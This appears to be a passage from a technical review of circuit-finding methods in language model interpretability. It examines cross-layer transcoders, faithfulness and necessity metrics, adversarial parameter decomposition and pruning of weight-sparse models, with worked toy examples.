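A circuit found in a modified model is only a hypothesis about the original. This applies to attribution graphs, which describe a replacement model that may reach the right output by a route the original doesn't take. Circuits made of the original model's own heads and neurons avoid this problem, but a small subgraph can still give the right answer because the components outside it happen to cancel each other out or push the output away from that answer. A match between outputs doesn't rule out either problem.

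### Disturbing the model and its replacement

A local replacement model gives the same logits as the original model on the prompt used to build it, whatever its features do. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change something inside the original model and check whether the rest of it responds as the graph predicts. They call the extent to which the two models respond alike to such changes "mechanistic faithfulness".

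One test, run on 20 prompts, removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores used in pruning, which combine paths of every length between two features. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs of features in the same order, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. Influence on the logits also predicted how much removing a feature would change the model's output, and did so better than the direct edges alone, which suggests that the longer paths in the graphs carry real information.

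However, influence scores have no signs, so this test compares only the sizes of effects. A graph that showed excitation where the model has inhibition would score just as well. Some of the agreement is built into the method. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, which excites C. To suppress A, the researchers subtract what A writes to the residual stream. They hold attention patterns fixed, so the change reaches B through the same matrices used to compute the edge from A to B. B therefore has to fall, almost by definition. Whether C also falls depends on how the original MLPs react, which the graph only approximates. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only these knock-on effects really test a graph.

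Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models as a whole. They made the same change in both and compared how each model's activations differed from their undisturbed values. One layer later, the cosine similarity of these differences was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The agreement worsened from layer to layer. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could be far off, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause these errors, because the original model rescales a disturbed stream and the local replacement model doesn't.

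These figures support claims about what a feature does within the next few layers, but they give much less support to a long chain of arrows from the first layers to the output.

### Fewer steps than the model takes

CLTs shorten the paths in a graph, which Ameisen and colleagues consider one of their most important advantages. They report an average path length from input to output of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

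Amplification is one source of the difference. In many models the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, so normalization shrinks whatever the early layers wrote. To keep that information available to later layers, the model has to rewrite it more strongly each time. Separate transcoders represent each repetition with its own feature, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single feature that writes to many layers.

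On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders includes a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapses these into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature will break the chain.

But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

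### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Nobody knows the true circuit in a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether a CLT has skipped a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, therefore uses a toy model with a known circuit. The researchers set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and detects whether $a$ differs from $b$ while $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first MLP layer has four neurons:

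$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure toward sparsity, it used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activate on a different one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and they write the final result directly. A graph built from this CLT would have arrows from the inputs straight to $i$ and none from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, although the model's second layer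 computes $i$ from those four values alone.

We can write a shortcut of this kind as a formula:

$$i' = \sum_{s=\pm1}\,\sum_{t=\pm1} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(a-b)+t(c-d)-3\big).$$

The two-step circuit's output $i$ equals the shortcut's output $i'$ on all 16 inputs, but we can tell the two apart by changing an intermediate value. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. If we set $e$ to zero, $i$ drops to 0, but $i'$ stays at 1 because the shortcut never uses $e$. An input outside the 16 can also distinguish them. For (2, −1, 1, 1), the two-step circuit gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

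The last example matters most to critics who care about an unfaithful circuit only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers hold that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same answer for all whole numbers, but a description of one is not a description of the other. Another objection is that a single layer could compute the toy function, so it may not matter that the CLT uses one. The researchers reply that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and this model solved it in two steps.

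### Why training favors the shortcut

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* traces the problem to the sparsity penalty, which increases little when an active feature writes to additional layers. The penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a combined length of $N$.

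The tanh in the penalty widens the gap. If the constant $c$ and the activations are 1, one feature that writes to four layers has a penalty of $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, while four features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$. No other term in the training objective rewards the CLT for keeping the intermediate steps.

It is less clear how much this incentive matters in practice. A lookup table for 16 inputs is small, but one for ordinary text could need far more features than a CLT has, which would give the CLT more reason to represent intermediate steps. The most direct remedy would be to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. In an informal trial with CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers, so the penalty may be only part of the explanation.

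Language models also show signs of this shift toward early layers. In CLTs for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the contribution to the top logit with a CLT, whereas the contribution built up steadily with depth with separate transcoders. Without a known circuit to compare against, we can't tell from this difference which tool is wrong.

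Researchers had already worked out part of how GPT-2 small compares years, which makes it a useful intermediate case. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model predicts a later year, and certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with about 590,000 features to see whether it would recover this mechanism.

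The most influential features responded to larger numbers in a sequence, but they worked differently from the neurons. One feature promoted late years in much the same way whatever the starting year was, so it could promote "62" even after "90". Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and it promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Together, such narrow features could still make the same comparison as the neurons. Goodfire chose the features from the graph for 1711, which may explain part of the mismatch. The CLT produced features relevant to the task, but they did not show each neuron's role.

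### What a faithfulness score measures

For a circuit made of a model's own components, researchers usually ask two things. The circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behavior with everything else removed, and necessary if removing it damages the behavior. A common faithfulness score measures sufficiency:

$$F = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ measures the behavior, for example as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component removed. As with the earlier scores for selected CLT features, 0 means the circuit restores none of the behavior and 1 means it restores all of it.

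Researchers remove a component by replacing its output, and the score depends on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 7 to the lead on the prompt under study, 5 on an average prompt, and 6 on a contrasting prompt. Replacing its output with zero lowers the lead by 7, while using the average output lowers it by 2 and using the output from the contrasting prompt lowers it by 1. Using zero removes even what the head contributes on every prompt, but it may put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. The other two replacements avoid this problem but leave in place the part of the head's contribution that the prompts share.

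*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) showed that faithfulness scores can be highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. Two circuits may therefore score differently only because researchers tested them differently.

Measuring necessity requires a control, because removing any large part of a model does some damage. Li and Subramani remove the circuit in one run, and in another they remove randomly chosen components of the same number and type. They then calculate

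$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}} .$$

Suppose the full model is right 90 percent of the time. If accuracy falls to 81 percent without the control set and to 45 percent without the circuit, the necessity is 0.4.

A low score doesn't always mean that a mechanism is absent, because a parallel mechanism may compensate for its loss. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to one answer, so they consider necessity too narrow a standard.

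### How removal can flatter a circuit

Suppose four components contribute +4, +3, −3 and −2 to the lead of the right answer, for a total of 2. The table shows the lead for several circuits. The middle column gives the lead when everything outside the circuit is removed. The last column gives the lowest lead a tester can produce by removing any subset of the outside components.

| Components in the circuit | Lead with all others removed | Lowest lead the tester can produce |
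|---|---|---|
| +4 | 4 | −1 |
| +4 and −2 | 2 | −1 |
| +4 and +3 | 7 | 2 |
| All four | 2 | 2 |

The circuit with +4 and −2 has a perfect faithfulness score of 1 because the two components outside it, +3 and −3, cancel. But each has a large effect on the output, and removing only the +3 makes the model give the wrong answer. The circuit with just +4 is even smaller and scores 2, twice as high as the full model, because it leaves out the components that count against the right answer.

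A method that searches for the smallest circuit with the best score will tend to find selections like these. One safeguard is to score a circuit by how close its output is to the model's instead of by its success at the task, so that a circuit that outperforms its model counts as inaccurate. This would rule out the circuit with only +4, but not the one with +4 and −2, which the usual test can't distinguish from the full model. Detecting that failure requires varying which outside components are removed.

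Causal scrubbing replaces the values of the removed parts with values the model computes on other texts. A stricter approach is to search for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds this stricter test into its method, adversarial parameter decomposition. The method splits up a model's weight matrices instead of its activations. It writes each matrix as

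$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

The terms $u_c v_c^{\top}$ are called subcomponents. Each responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes along one direction in its output, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up to exactly the original matrix. With no terms removed, the decomposed model is therefore the original model, whereas a CLT gives an approximation of it.

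A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ that can take any value from $g_c$ to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays whole, while one with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, and the model's output should hardly change in any of these cases. The remainder always counts as unimportant.

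Checking every combination of masks would take far too many runs, so during training the researchers use random masks along with adversarial ones, which an optimizer adjusts to make the output as wrong as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small and discourage any one of them from being important too often.

This rules out the trick in the four-component example, because the +3 and −3 could not both count as unimportant if removing only one of them would change the output. The method also discourages feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general feature into many narrow ones. It does so because unneeded copies would often stay on under partial masks and distort the output. When the number of available subcomponents grew eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their features.

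They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were active at an average token. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 when each mask was set to its lowest allowed value, the importance score.

The decomposition doesn't withstand an adversary that searches for damaging masks. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, where 0 would mean identical predictions. After 160 steps it was above 25. But complete robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary with enough freedom can combine many tiny effects that would never line up in practice, as in the worst-case error bounds in the proofs described earlier. To limit this, the adversary in this test had to apply the same choices to a whole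 batch of texts.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The researchers compare two ways of pruning the subcomponents for a single prediction. One way looks for a small set that makes the prediction likely when everything else is removed. The other also requires the prediction to survive random and adversarial masks. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The two graphs for this prediction give the following probabilities:

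| Subcomponents in the graph | Others removed | Others masked at random | Others masked adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to explain. Four of its subcomponents carry information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Someone who tested the graph only by removing everything else could conclude that it contains all the relevant computation and that the rest of the model interferes with it.

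The adversarial test shows otherwise. The researchers explain that these six subcomponents make "her" more likely but don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. In normal use the model has to suppress those pathways, and at least some of the other 144 subcomponents probably help with this.

The large graph also outperforms the model when everything outside it is removed, so that result doesn't distinguish the two graphs. Only the adversarial column shows a difference between them. Even there, the large graph scores below the model's 0.586, and the researchers conclude that it still misses some of the relevant computation.

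Their analysis of bracket closing shows that plain removal can make a necessary part of the model look unnecessary. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting certain outputs of the second attention layer from the full model lowers the probability to 0.015. Deleting the corresponding subcomponents from the pruned graph, with everything else already removed, leaves it at about 1, but under adversarial masks it falls to 0.021.

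The researchers expect the same problem wherever someone selects a subgraph by removing the rest without adversarial masks, as in much of the published work on circuits. The small graph still describes the main positive contributions to "her" quite well, because its two pathways correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the large graph. It is misleading only if read as a complete account of what the prediction depends on.

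A small graph can also suggest an experiment. The researchers again found a graph with six subcomponents for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". When they ran the "princess" prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to male pronouns unless information about a female person overrides that default.

The adversarially pruned graph is a better account but harder to read. The researchers trace only its main paths and don't try to explain all 150 subcomponents. Its arrows are also gradients, so they may not describe the effects of larger changes.

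### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Another way to get small circuits is to train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Researchers then prune the model for a narrow task, which often leaves a few dozen nodes that a person can follow. A replication on three simple language tasks largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones at the same performance. It also found several ways in which the circuits misrepresented the models.

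Pruning can produce a small, accurate circuit for something the model doesn't do. The model normally continues a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she". A nonsense task instead required "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the model's actual behavior was easier to reproduce with this method.

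Circuits for real tasks also differed from the original computation. In one, the full model's attention head attended strongly to the name, but the pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so its head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded only to names, so the head did not need to single out the name. In other circuits, individual nodes had different meanings than in the full model. For example, one node separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

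A pruned circuit can differ from the full model in ways that lead to wrong predictions. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, and the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81 percent of new prompts in which both people had the same gender, so it can't rely mainly on the second rule. But many of the pruned circuits got almost all of those prompts wrong. The same pruning procedure produced circuits with opposite behavior when it started from different random points.

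Normalization can also let a pruned circuit score well without reproducing the model's own mechanism. As shown earlier, removing part of the stream shrinks the divisor and so enlarges what is left. Suppose pruning changes the final stream vector from (1, 7) to (0.5, 0.5), and only the first coordinate supports the right answer. Pruning has halved that coordinate, but after normalization it is five times as large as before. Holding the divisor at its original value prevents this, and circuits then had to be much larger to perform as well. This only partly solved the problem, because circuits from the larger model did better on same-gender prompts but those from the smaller model did worse.

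All of this is evidence against the pruning procedure, not against training sparse models. Attribution graphs may be less prone to these problems, because the usual pruning ranks nodes by influence instead of searching for the set that gives the best output. This expectation is reasonable but needs its own test, ideally on prompts where the graph yields a definite prediction about new behavior.

### Consistent circuits that aren't specific

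A circuit can pass tests of necessity and still reveal little about the task. In Li and Subramani's comparison, described earlier, circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, while neuron circuits were specific to a task but not consistent across prompts.

MLP layers account for much of this. They make up about 4 percent of the heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.2 3B, but up to 41 percent of those in a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, one of the scoring methods selected circuits made up almost entirely of MLP layers. A whole MLP layer takes part in many unrelated computations, so it will appear in most circuits, and removing it will damage most tasks. Finding one in a circuit therefore narrows down the mechanism very little.

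Recurrence across prompts also did not reliably show whether the model needed a circuit. On a task with Boolean expressions, the same heads and MLP layers recurred across prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing the random control set. On most tasks, neuron circuits were often necessary even though they overlapped little between prompts.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with both zero and average values and reached the same conclusions. The scoring method had some effect on the results. The difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's, reported earlier as 0.7 percentage points, rose to 5.4 points with the other scoring method. That is still small, but it suggests that some methods isolate a task better than others.

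Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from features, a possible compromise between whole layers and single neurons, don't provide both consistency and specificity either. This fits the earlier finding that CLT features are often too specific to recur across similar prompts. Grouping features by hand can make the diagram stable again, but the grouping then needs its own test.

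### Graphs as hypotheses

Attribution graphs are best defended as a source of hypotheses rather than as finished explanations. Ameisen and colleagues use them to generate hypotheses about specific mechanisms, which they then test in the original model. A graph with errors can still be valuable if it leads to an experiment no one would otherwise have tried.

Several predictions drawn from the graphs held up. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the name to basketball features and another from "sport" to features that promote the names of sports. Suppressing either the Michael Jordan features or the sport features greatly changed the "basketball" logit but had a comparatively small effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel.

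The earlier graph for 36 + 59 has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size, which allowed a sharper test. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, so the last digit changed but the size remained about right. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. These results support the two routes but not a detailed account of how the last digit changes. The 8 could be the last digit of 9 + 9, but the same reasoning would predict 92 in the second case, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

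Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually change a group of features at once and check only whether the effects go in the predicted direction. They also try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. To change the output noticeably, they often have to push features to negative values instead of switching them off. Each of these choices makes it easier for a prediction to succeed, and the tests check much less precise predictions than a graph's edges imply. A stronger test would fix the layers and the strength of the intervention in advance and predict the size of the effect on each later feature.

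Interventions can also help when two graphs conflict. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software license and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* is based partly on this case. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph suggests a memorized lookup, with most connections leading back to the first two layers. The graph from separate transcoders also contains features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for words about selling.

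The verb features aren't specific to the license. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model could not have memorized. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

This is good evidence that the model can use a general grammatical step here. It doesn't show how the model usually retrieves the license, and the researchers concede that some of the intermediate structure might be an artifact of using separate transcoders. As a more direct test, they recommend blocking what passes from the earlier layer to the later one. The behavior should persist if the layers merely repeat the same feature, but fail if the later layer needs the earlier one's result to compute something new. In that case, a graph that leaves out the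 step is wrong.
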